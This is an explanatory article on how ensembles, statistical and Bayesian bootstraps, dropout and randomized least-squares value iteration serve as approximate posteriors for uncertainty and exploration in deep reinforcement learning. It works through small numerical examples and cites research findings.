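# Ensembles and Bootstrapping as Approximate Posteriors in Deep Reinforcement Learning

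## What stands in for a posterior in deep reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. It acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks store what the agent has learned. A single network gives an answer for every situation, even those absent from its data, without indicating how much data supports that answer. A common remedy is an ensemble, a set of networks, called members, trained for the same task from different starting weights, on different resamplings of the data, or both. Where the members' predictions differ widely, researchers take the disagreement, or spread, as a sign that the agent lacks data. Used this way, the ensemble stands in for a posterior, which is the probability distribution over unknown quantities given the data.

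### A robot at a junction

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from a junction to a loading dock. The robot is the agent, and its state is its position. At each step it takes an action, receives a reward (1 on reaching the dock, 0 otherwise) and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines the agent's aim as maximizing the expected sum of discounted future rewards. A reward delayed by k steps is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

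A known corridor takes the robot to the dock in five steps. With γ = 0.9, this route is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Beside the corridor is a door that the robot has never opened. If the passage behind it leads to the dock, the trip takes two steps and is worth 0.9. If the passage is a dead end, the robot spends two steps going in and back before taking the corridor, so the trip is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

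These figures are values of a Q-function, which gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking a given action in a given state. An agent can learn a Q-function one step at a time by moving its current estimate part of the way towards a temporal-difference (TD) target, which is the observed reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. Say the robot's estimate is 0.50 for the corridor and 0.73 for the first position inside it. The first step earns no reward, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.66. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the corridor rises to about 0.52. Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind, uses the estimated value of the best available action in the next state as that state's value.

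The robot could instead learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. It would then compare routes by simulating them.

A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may keep using a familiar corridor and never learn what is behind a door. The simplest fix is to have it act at random in a small, fixed fraction of steps. But as Murphy points out, the robot then keeps trying every action at some minimum rate, even when it already knows the action's effects well. To explore better, it needs some representation of what it does not know.

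### What Bayes' rule would give

A Bayesian agent treats the layout itself as the unknown. It starts from a prior, a probability for each possible model of the environment, and revises it as evidence arrives. Guez and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, write the revision for unknown dynamics as

P(model | history) ∝ P(history | model) × P(model).

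The robot starts with even odds on "through passage" and "dead end". Its sensor finds no draught under the door, which happens at 80% of dead ends and 20% of through passages. The posterior probability of a through passage is then (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2.

One reason to use this procedure comes from decision theory. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from the result that some Bayesian rule can improve on any decision rule that is not Bayesian. The procedure requires the prior to give some probability to the true environment, which *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) states as an assumption. If the door opens onto a lift shaft and no model includes one, applying Bayes' rule will keep dividing the probability between two wrong answers.

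In small environments, the posterior can be computed by counting. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when the number of states is finite, a Dirichlet distribution can represent the belief about each action's outcome. Its parameters are effectively counts of how often each state followed another. With two outcomes and a uniform prior, the probability of success on the next attempt after w successes and l failures is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). Linear models with Gaussian noise also have an exact formula for the posterior.

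Neural networks have no simple formula for the posterior over their weights, which often number in the millions. Bayes' rule still gives the relative probability of two settings of the weights, but computing the probability of a prediction requires integrating over all settings. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid the integral by drawing a sequence of settings that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) argues for trying these methods again, but reports that in early attempts common samplers often got stuck in low-probability regions, and more sophisticated ones were very slow in high dimensions.

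One cause is redundancy, which *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) discusses at length. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the network's weights but not the function it computes. A layer of 100 hidden units therefore has 100! equivalent arrangements of every solution.

Enough hardware overcomes some of this. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler guaranteed to reach the true posterior in the limit, in parallel over hundreds of TPUs (Google's chips for machine learning). *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) still described this as the largest experiment of its kind, and the sampler as highly impractical. More recently, *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026)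 reports that sampling posteriors with millions of dimensions is feasible enough to be scientifically useful, but warns that a sampler's record can look flat while hiding exponentially slow changes. An agent that keeps collecting data, however, would have to update this computation repeatedly.

Even with an exact posterior, the agent would still have to work out how to act on it optimally. The best plan must account for how each future observation would change the agent's belief, and the number of possible beliefs grows quickly. Murphy puts this number on the order of h²ⁿ for n slot machines and h pulls, or about 100 million for two machines and 100 pulls.

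### A handful of networks instead

An ensemble replaces posterior samples, which would take too much computation to draw. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) gives the informal reason why this might work: networks that start from different random weights tend to reach different minima of the training loss, and their predictions then vary more on inputs they were not trained on.

Training each ensemble member on resampled data can make the members more varied. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) trained five dynamics models, each on N transitions drawn at random, with replacement, from the N recorded. Some transitions appear several times in a sample, and for large N about 37% do not appear at all. This method is the statistical bootstrap, which refits an estimator on resampled data to see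 how much the estimate varies.

"Bootstrapping" has a second meaning in reinforcement learning. Murphy uses it for TD learning, where an estimate moves towards a target that itself contains an estimate, as when the robot updated its value for the junction using its value for the corridor. This procedure doesn't resample data or measure uncertainty. Bootstrapped DQN, an exploration algorithm, is named after the statistical bootstrap, but its members are Q-networks that learn from TD targets, so they also bootstrap in the TD sense.

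Izmailov and colleagues tested how close ensembles come to the posterior on fixed datasets by comparing the ensembles' predictions with those of their computationally intensive sampler. The predictions differed, but ensembles came about as close as a sampler that needs less computation and adds noise to ordinary training. They came closer than standard variational inference, which fits a distribution of a simple shape to the weights. Izmailov and colleagues also note that an ensemble represents only the modes of the posterior, its separate peaks, and so leaves out the range of plausible networks around each peak. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) similarly concludes from such studies that approximations requiring little computation often differ substantially from the reference. The term "approximate posterior" therefore fairly describes the role an ensemble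 plays, but it supports a claim about the ensemble's accuracy only where someone has checked it.

### The coin

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would disappear with enough of it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment itself and would remain. For example, if an agent starts with a uniform belief about a coin's probability of heads and then sees equal numbers of heads and tails, the standard deviation of its belief falls from 0.29 before the first flip to 0.14 after ten flips and 0.016 after a thousand. The outcome of the next flip is still as unpredictable as the first, because the flip itself is random.

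The variance of the next flip splits exactly into two parts. If μ is the probability of heads, the first part is the average of μ(1 − μ), which comes from the coin, and the second is the variance of μ, which comes from ignorance of μ. The total is 0.25 both before the first flip and after the thousandth, but ignorance accounts for a third of it at the start and about a thousandth at the end. An agent therefore cannot tell from a forecast of "fifty-fifty" whether it would learn anything from further flips.

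Chua and colleagues make the same distinction in their dynamics models. Each ensemble member outputs a probability distribution over next states, whose width represents aleatoric uncertainty, while the differences between members represent epistemic uncertainty. Osband and colleagues use the coin to show that distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole distribution of returns rather than only the mean, as a Q-function does, does not approximate a posterior. As the flips accumulate, the learned distribution keeps its mass at heads and tails, whereas the posterior over the probability of heads concentrates around one half. An agent that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty can waste time. Murphy describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent rewarded for surprise is drawn to a source of pure noise because the noise remains unpredictable.

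The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not always firm. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual account contains contradictions. One difficulty is that whether uncertainty counts as irreducible depends partly on the class of models. For example, a gate that closes on a timetable looks random to a robot without a clock. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) shows that when a model is badly biased, the aleatoric estimate exceeds the true noise because it includes error from the model's poor fit. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that ensembles often mix the two kinds of uncertainty, which makes it hard to tell a poorly understood action from a risky one.

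### Learning without a second look

So far the robot has been able to open the door and look. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction. Suppose the robot has only an earlier machine's log of ten thousand trips, all through the corridor. The log is enough to determine the corridor's value, but it contains nothing about the door. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out more generally that epistemic uncertainty can persist even in large datasets when a biased policy collected them.

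Errors also have different consequences offline. Q-learning favours the action with the highest estimate, so it favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. If the robot wrongly values the door at 0.9 while it can still interact, it opens the door, loses two steps and corrects the estimate. Offline, it can't test the estimate by opening the door, so the error carries over into the finished policy.

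### Sampling, averaging, guarding

An agent with a set of plausible models or Q-functions can use them in three main ways. In an ensemble of five, for instance, one member might predict a through passage and the other four a dead end, which matches the posterior of 0.2 above.

To explore, an agent can use Thompson sampling, which draws one sample from its belief and acts as if that sample were true. It therefore selects each action with the probability that the action is the best one. Posterior sampling applies this to whole environments. The agent draws a model at the start of an episode, follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends, and then updates its belief. Bootstrapped DQN does much the same with one randomly chosen Q-network per episode. The robot would open the door on one trip in five until it found out what was there. Opening it the first time lowers expected reward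 by 0.05 compared with taking the corridor. If there is a through passage, every later trip gains 0.24, so two later trips are enough to make up the loss in expectation.

To plan, the agent averages over the samples and picks the action with the best average. PETS, the algorithm of Chua and colleagues, plans this way with its five dynamics models. The door averages 0.61 and the corridor 0.66, so the robot stays in the corridor. The average covers only the current trip and leaves out the value of what the robot would learn.

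A cautious agent guards against the samples that predict bad outcomes. In offline reinforcement learning, a common method is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward or value where the ensemble indicates uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, penalizes actions on which its Q-functions differ, on the reasoning that their values differ more where data are scarce. The penalty matters most when the average value is high, as in the second row below, where four of the five members predict a through passage.

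| Members predicting a through passage | Follow one member at random | Average value of the door | Average minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | door on 20% of trips | 0.61: take the corridor | 0.31: take the corridor |
| 4 of 5 | door on 80% of trips | 0.83: take the door | 0.53: take the corridor |

Five members also approximate a posterior only coarsely. If they were independent draws from a belief that gives the through passage a probability of 0.2, all five would predict a dead end about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The spread would then be zero, and the robot would never open the door under any of the three rules. Trained networks are also not independent draws, since they usually share an architecture and most of their data.

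## When does training on perturbed data amount to sampling from a posterior?

A training run ends with a single set of weights, so the members of an ensemble disagree only if the data, the targets or the starting weights vary between their runs. The size of the disagreement depends on what varies and by how much, and in general it need not match that of a posterior. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, it can match exactly if the perturbations have the right size. Deep ensembles omit some of those perturbations, and researchers have long disputed how to interpret the resulting disagreement.

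### Resampling three numbers

Bradley Efron proposed the statistical bootstrap in 1979. Suppose the observations are 1, 2 and 3, and the estimate is their mean. Drawing three of them with replacement gives 27 equally likely resamples. One is 1, 1, 1, with a mean of 1, and seven have a mean of 2. Over all 27, the resampled mean averages 2 and has a variance of 2/9, or about 0.22.

Each resample gives every observation a weight equal to its share of the draws. In *The Bayesian Bootstrap* (1981), Donald Rubin replaced these weights with continuous ones from a flat Dirichlet distribution, under which all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one are equally likely. For three observations, the weights can be the lengths of the three pieces made by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at two random points. The weighted mean again averages 2, with a variance of 1/6, or about 0.17.

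Rubin's draws are true posterior samples, but for an unusual model. The unknown is the whole distribution of the data, and the prior is proportional to 1/(p₁p₂…p_k), where the p's are the probabilities of the k possible values. Under this prior, any value that hasn't occurred in the data gets a posterior probability of zero. The statistical bootstrap has the same limitation, since it can only resample observed values.

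### The exact case

A different perturbation gives exact samples from a more ordinary posterior. This is Lemma 3 in the 2018 paper by Osband and colleagues. Suppose each target is y = θᵀx + noise, where x is a known input, θ is an unknown vector of coefficients, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The prior for θ is Gaussian with mean m and covariance λI, where I is the identity matrix. If the inputs form the rows of a matrix X, then the posterior is Gaussian with

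covariance A⁻¹ and mean A⁻¹(Xᵀy/σ² + m/λ), where A = XᵀX/σ² + I/λ.

To draw a sample by training instead, add fresh noise of variance σ² to every target, which gives noisy targets ỹ. Draw a random coefficient vector θ̃ from the prior. Then find the θ that minimizes

Σ(ỹᵢ − θᵀxᵢ)² + (σ²/λ)‖θ − θ̃‖².

This is ordinary least squares on noisy targets, with a penalty that pulls the solution towards the random draw from the prior.

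The proof starts by setting the derivative to zero and dividing by σ², which gives Aθ = Xᵀỹ/σ² + θ̃/λ. The solution is a linear function of ỹ and θ̃, which are both Gaussian, so it is Gaussian too, and only its mean and covariance remain to check. Replacing ỹ and θ̃ with their means, y and m, gives the posterior mean. The noisy targets contribute XᵀX/σ² to the covariance of the right-hand side, and the prior draw contributes I/λ. These add up to A, so the covariance of the solution is A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance.

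One can also reach the same minimum by writing θ as θ̃ + φ and training only φ, with a penalty on the size of φ. The prior draw then becomes a fixed function added to a trainable one, which is the idea behind prior functions in deep agents.

Suppose the earlier observations 1, 2 and 3 are noisy measurements of one unknown mean, with a noise variance of 1 and a prior of N(0, 1). Bayes' rule adds the precisions (the inverses of the variances), 3 from the data and 1 from the prior, so the posterior has a variance of 1/4 and a mean of 6/4 = 1.5. Training on perturbed data gives the solution (ỹ₁ + ỹ₂ + ỹ₃ + θ̃)/4, where ỹ₁, ỹ₂ and ỹ₃ are the noisy targets and θ̃ is a draw from the prior. If the targets are 1.4, 1.2 and 3.3 and the prior draw is −0.7, the sample is 1.3. Over many draws, the samples have a mean of 6/4 = 1.5 and, since each of the four terms has a variance of 1, a variance of 4/16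 = 0.25, the same as the posterior.

Both perturbations are necessary. The variance falls to 3/16 with noisy targets and a penalty that always pulls towards 0, and to 1/16 with random prior draws and the original targets.

The next table compares the posterior variance with that of the two bootstraps on four small datasets, all with a mean of 2.

| Observations | Posterior | Statistical bootstrap | Bayesian bootstrap |
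|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With a single observation, or several equal ones, every resample is the same, so the bootstraps estimate zero uncertainty. The posterior variance stays above zero because the model includes a known amount of noise, even when the observations don't vary.

Unlike the posterior calculation, the statistical bootstrap doesn't need to be given the noise variance, because it uses the scatter of the data instead. With 100 observations whose variance is 1, it gives a variance of 0.0100, against 0.0099 for the posterior. Osband and colleagues cite theoretical results that the bootstrap's predictions converge at a near-optimal rate when it serves as an approximate posterior. In their deep agent, they resample the data rather than add Gaussian noise, so that the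 perturbation can vary from state to state. The bootstrap is less reliable with small amounts of data, which is when an exploring agent most needs a good estimate of its uncertainty.

### What a very wide ensemble samples

The proof of Lemma 3 fails when the model is nonlinear in its weights, as a deep network is, because the minimizing weights are then not a linear function of the perturbations. The loss also usually has many minima, and training stops near one of them.

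Standard deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, are even further from the lemma. All members train on the same targets with the same loss, without noise on the targets or a pull towards a prior draw. They differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they see the data. For a single unknown mean, every member ends at 2, so the ensemble has no spread. Starting weights affect the result only when a network has enough weights to fit the data in many ways.

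He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, work out what that trace looks like in very wide networks. As the layers of a network grow wider, training moves each weight less and less, and the output comes to depend on the weights almost linearly. (It remains nonlinear in the input.) The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at two inputs, and it measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output at x. At infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random start and doesn't change during training. Training on squared error until the fit is perfect then gives

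f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(Y − f₀(X)),

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels and f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training. The network corrects this function by its errors at the training inputs, and the kernel carries those corrections over to x.

The formula splits into two parts. The first, Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y, contains the labels and is the same for every member. The second, f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X), differs between members and contains no labels. The spread at x therefore depends on the architecture and the training inputs, but not on the labels.

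The members form a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, but their spread is not that of a posterior. The members generalize according to the kernel Θ, so the starting functions would need a covariance proportional to Θ for the result to be a posterior. Their actual covariance, K, includes only the last layer's contribution to Θ.

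The variance of a standard ensemble can differ from the posterior variance under either kernel, as a small example with values picked for easy arithmetic shows. The example has one training input and one test input. Θ is 2 at each input and 1 between them, and K is 1 at each and 0.8 between them, so half of any correction at the training input carries over to the test input. The ensemble's variance at the test input is 1 − 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.45. A posterior with prior covariance Θ would have a variance of 2 − 1²/2 = 1.5, and one with prior covariance K would have 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the training label changes from 0 to 100, the ensemble's mean prediction at the test input moves from 0 to 50, but all three variances stay the same.

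He and colleagues obtain a posterior by supplying the missing variance. Before training, they add a fixed random function, δ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·θ*, to each member, where θ₀ is the member's starting weights and θ* is a second random set of weights with the last layer's weights set to zero. This function has covariance Θ − K, so the starting functions now have covariance Θ. Training doesn't change δ, so the network learns exactly as before. In the infinite-width limit, each trained member is then an exact posterior sample for noise-free labels. For noisy labels, He and colleagues add the noisy targets and the penalty from Lemma 3. Noisy targets and the penalty alone wouldn't be enough in a wide network, because they leave the mismatch between K and Θ in place.

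They also prove that the corrected ensemble is never more confident than the standard one in this limit. Whether the added caution helps depends on the test data. After training on the first 700,000 flights in a set of 2008 delay records, corrected ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones on the flights that came next but better on flights from later in the year. When trained on handwritten digits, their error rate was about 0.2 percentage points higher on new digits. When the test also included images of letters, which the networks could only get wrong, their error rate on predictions made with at least 60% confidence was over 15 points lower. A similar test with photographs, where some test images came from a different collection than the training images, showed no clear difference.

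The spread does not depend on the labels, and neither does the spread of the exact posterior in Lemma 3, since A contains X but not y. When the noise variance is known and the features are fixed, only the number and position of the inputs affect the uncertainty. Real networks have finite width, and their features change to fit the labels during training, which He and colleagues list among the effects their analysis leaves out.

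*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) extends the analysis to ensembles of Q-functions in which each member learns the value of one fixed policy from its own TD targets. The rewards affect the members' average but not their spread, whose formula contains only the initial functions, the kernel and the discount factor. Suppose the warehouse robot has two logs with identical movements, but every delivery earned 1 in the first log and 0 in the second. The members of an ensemble of very wide networks would disagree about the door by the same amount in both cases.

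### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argued that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) summarizes their argument that common priors are vague enough for the posterior to concentrate near the weights that best fit the data. Training finds such weights, so the trained ensemble members can be treated as approximate posterior samples.

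One objection is that an ensemble can reach plausible solutions in the wrong proportions. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), a paper on models of people's choices, notes that random starts may converge to the same mode and that different modes may have very different posterior probabilities. Suppose the posterior has two modes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and half of all random starts lead to each. On average, an ensemble then gives each mode a weight of one half, and adding members only reduces the variation around that wrong value.

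The other part of the problem is that an optimizer stops at a peak. In the example with one unknown mean, members that climb the posterior density all end at 1.5, however many there are, whereas the posterior has a variance of 0.25. More generally, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that independent training doesn't guarantee samples from the right distribution. Some samplers reach the right distribution by adding carefully scaled noise to each training step. Repulsive ensembles instead train the members together, with a term that pushes similar members apart. According to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), researchers have applied this term to the weights, the internal features, the gradients with respect to the input, and the functions themselves. Repelling functions is appealing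 because two networks can have very different weights and still make identical predictions.

In practice the correction has helped little. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses deep ensembles to forecast El Niño, notes that they don't converge to the true posterior even with infinitely many members. It also cites earlier work in which ensembles theoretically guaranteed to converge did not outperform ordinary ones. This may be because deep networks have so many modes that a few independently trained members rarely reach the same one.

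Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues claim that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging, not just an approximation of it. Their argument uses empirical Bayes, in which the prior is learned from the data. If any prior is allowed, the one that makes the data most probable puts all its mass on weights that maximize the likelihood. All those weights explain the data equally well, so applying Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative probabilities, and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble of perfectly trained networks is one such distribution.

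The mathematics is correct, but the result offers little support for reading disagreement as uncertainty. Five copies of a single network that maximizes the likelihood satisfy the same conditions, yet they don't disagree at all. For the observations 1, 2 and 3, for example, the learned prior puts all its probability on a mean of 2. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors may be too strong and that their result gives no way to choose among them. They also note that the result doesn't contradict the earlier objections, which assume a prior fixed in advance.

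How closely an ensemble approximates the posterior for a prior fixed in advance has to be measured. The most direct evidence is still the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by Izmailov and colleagues in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, which used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ensemble of 50 networks chose the same class as the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler for 91.5% of the test images. Agreement was 85.5% for a single network, 88.8% for standard variational inference, and 92.7% for the best of the samplers that need less computation. One chain of the reference sampler agreed with the other two on 94.0% of the images, so no method could be expected to do much better.

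The ensemble agreed less with the sampler on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. It matched the sampler on 79.3% of them, while the sampler's own chains matched each other on 86.0%. Yet the ensemble was more accurate on these images, with 77.0% correct against the sampler's 70.9%. A closer approximation to the posterior therefore does not always predict better when the test data differ from the training data.

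Nobody can prove that the reference runs behind these figures had converged. The chains gave similar predictions but had not fully mixed in the space of weights, and *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* mentions later doubts about whether they covered the whole posterior. The comparison also covers only averaged predictions, whereas an agent that explores or acts cautiously relies on the differences between ensemble members. Members that all give a coin a 50% chance of heads have the same average prediction as members split evenly between certainty of heads and certainty of tails. In a small regression example in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), an ensemble's mean and spread both differed clearly from those of a Monte Carlo sampler, although the general shape was similar.

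More recently, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* tested whether ensembles improve when they cover the region around each mode as well as the mode itself. It trained each of its models 30 times and built ensembles of up to 20 members, with and without an approximate posterior around each member. These local posteriors helped single networks, but with ten or more members, plain ensembles had the best average rank for the probability they gave to the correct answers on familiar data. Ensembles with local posteriors did slightly better on unfamiliar data, though often with worse results on familiar data.

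*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks trained in advance to make Bayesian predictions on tables of data. The ensembles beat their average member at every model size, by 1.7 to 3.1% in log predictive density within the range of the original training. With 1,000 rows of data, an ensemble performed about as well as a single network of the next larger size.

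That last result fits a finding by Abe and colleagues, discussed by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble gives uncertainty estimates of about the same quality. Ensembles may owe much of their success in these tests to better average predictions rather than to the diversity of their members. Good scores on prediction benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that disagreement among members behaves like posterior uncertainty.

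Osband and colleagues give a simple example where training on perturbed data doesn't amount to sampling from a posterior. They fitted small networks to eleven points on a line, ten with a target of 0 and the last with a target of 5. An ensemble that varied only the starting weights showed almost no uncertainty, even far from the data. Resampling the data produced widely spread predictions past the last point, because some resamples left that point out. Past the other end of the data, where the targets were all 0, the members still agreed almost completely.

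### Dropout

Dropout can produce varied predictions from a single network, which takes less computation than training several. It switches off randomly chosen units during training, originally to prevent overfitting. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions and treating the varying outputs as approximate posterior samples.

In Lemma 1 of their 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues identify a basic problem with treating dropout as an approximate posterior. Training with dropout minimizes a loss averaged over the data and over the random choice of which units to drop. Duplicating every data point leaves this average unchanged, so the fitted weights are the same. The network still drops units at the same rate, so the spread of its predictions is the same whether the dataset contains each point once or a thousand times.

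Suppose a network estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 3 as the sum of ten weights, and dropout switches off each weight half the time. Without a penalty on the weights, the best value for each is 2/5.5, or about 0.36. The estimate then averages 1.82 and has a variance of 0.33. Duplicating the data reduces the posterior variance from 0.25 to 0.14, but the dropout variance stays at 0.33. The dropout standard deviation is also wrongly proportional to the average estimate, so it would be zero for the observations −1, 0 and 1.

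Standard deep ensembles also fail the duplication test, but in the opposite direction. If the members are very wide and fit their training data exactly, they all agree at an input after a single noisy observation there, so repeating the observation can't reduce their disagreement any further. An agent that relies on such an ensemble may stop exploring too early, whereas one that relies on dropout at a fixed rate never stops.

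Osband and colleagues prove this second claim for a choice between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. If an agent uses Thompson sampling with a suitable posterior, its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls. If dropout replaces the posterior, it can switch off all the units that support the better machine at once, however much data the agent has. For ten such units and a dropout rate of one half, their deliberately loose bound means that the agent picks the worse machine at least once in about 2,000 pulls on average, indefinitely. Concrete dropout, which learns the rate from the data, improves the approximation as data accumulate, but Osband and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee how quickly.

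## How does doubt about later rewards reach earlier decisions?

The linear regression in the previous section had fixed targets with known noise. A Q-function is trained on TD targets, which contain value estimates that may themselves be uncertain. An agent often has plenty of data about the first steps of a route and almost none about its end. To decide whether the route is worth trying, the agent needs its estimate of the first step's value to reflect its doubt about the end.

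### Four members and two states

Suppose the four members of an ensemble value state 2 at 0, 2, 4 and 6. State 1 leads to state 2 without a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. If each member trains on its own TD target, the members value state 1 at 0, 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4. Their standard deviation is 2.01, lower than the 2.24 at state 2 only because of the discount. If all four train on the mean target, 0.9 × 3, they no longer disagree about state 1, because every member values it at 2.7.

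The average is 2.7 either way, but the agent behaves differently. Suppose it follows one randomly chosen member per episode and can also stop at state 1 for a guaranteed reward of 3. If each member uses its own target, the agent continues to state 2 in half of the episodes, because two of the members predict more than 3 there. If all members use the mean target, it always stops and never learns whether state 2 is worth 6.

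Own targets give the right answer because going on from state 1 is worth exactly 0.9 times whatever state 2 is worth. The two unknown values rise and fall together, and a plausible sample has to keep them together. In Lemma 2 of their 2018 paper on prior functions, Osband and colleagues show what happens to a method that ignores this link. Let Y be an uncertain target with mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y², and let X be the value to fit, with mean μ and variance σ². If X and Y are independent, the expected squared error is

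E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y².

The fit cannot change σ_Y², and the other two terms are smallest when μ = μ_Y and σ = 0. The fitted value therefore has the right mean but no uncertainty, however uncertain the target is. Osband and colleagues point out that most applications of variational inference to reinforcement learning at the time used this loss. The failure occurs even when the method could represent the true posterior, so poor approximation is not the cause. If each of the four members trained, at every step, on the target of a randomly chosen member, the same thing would happen and all four would settle at 2.7.

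### Randomized least-squares value iteration

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes exploration as deep when it accounts for what an action will allow the agent to learn later. In the paper's example, a boat starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. Each step moves it down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, with equal probability. Each step to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. The agent must also learn which of its two actions moves the boat right in each cell.

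An agent that acts at random reaches the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ per episode. For N = 50, reaching it takes about a million billion episodes on average. An agent that values only immediate information does no better, because once it knows which action means "right" in the first cell, another step to the right lowers its reward and gives it no new information. An agent that uses posterior sampling guesses that the chest holds treasure in about half of all episodes, and in those episodes it heads for the chest. On average, it learns the best policy within 2N episodes, or 100 for N = 50.

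Randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) produces such guesses without computing a posterior. When episodes have a fixed number of steps, RLSVI runs the following procedure before each one.

1. Copy all the recorded transitions and add fresh Gaussian noise to every reward.
2. Draw a random value for each state and action from a Gaussian prior.
3. Starting with the last time step, fit a Q-function to the noisy rewards by least squares, with a penalty that pulls it towards the prior draw.
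4. Move back one time step. Each target is now the noisy reward plus the highest value that the Q-function just fitted gives in the next state. Fit again, and continue back to the first time step.
5. Take the highest-valued action at every step of the episode, add the new transitions to the record, and start again with new noise.

Each fit is the regression on perturbed data from the previous section. When a table holds a separate value for each state and action, the fitted value is simply

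(sum of the n noisy targets + prior draw) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. If the noise and the prior both have variance β, this adds a variance of β/(n + 1) to whatever uncertainty the targets already carry.

In a simple example, β = 1, there is no discount, and the prior mean is zero. At state 2, one action always gives a reward of 1, and the agent has tried another action only once, when it also gave 1. At state 1, the agent can either take a certain 1.2 or go on to state 2. It has tried every action except the uncertain one often enough for the noise in their fitted values to average out. Without random noise or prior draws, the fitted value of the uncertain action is 0.5, and the agent takes the 1.2 forever. RLSVI instead samples that value from a distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. If the noise is 1.6 and the prior draw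 is 0.4, for example, the sampled value is (1 + 1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1.5, and the fitted value at state 1 of going on to state 2 is then also 1.5. The sampled value exceeds 1.2 in about 16% of episodes, and in those the agent goes to state 2 and tries the uncertain action again. After a hundred tries that each gave 1, it exceeds 1.2 in less than 2% of episodes.

The noise has to stay the same while values are propagated backwards. Osband and colleagues also describe a version for environments where the agent can return to the same state. This version fits the same data once for each step of the planning horizon. If it drew new noise for every fit, a value several steps back would combine optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the same reward, which would partly cancel.

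Noise drawn independently at each time step can also cancel out. Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by drawing one random number per episode and multiplying it by a local scale at each state and action. Over H steps with a noise scale of σ each, independent draws add up to a standard deviation of σ√H, whereas a shared draw gives σH. The shared draw therefore needs much less noise at each step to give the same chance of an optimistic estimate.

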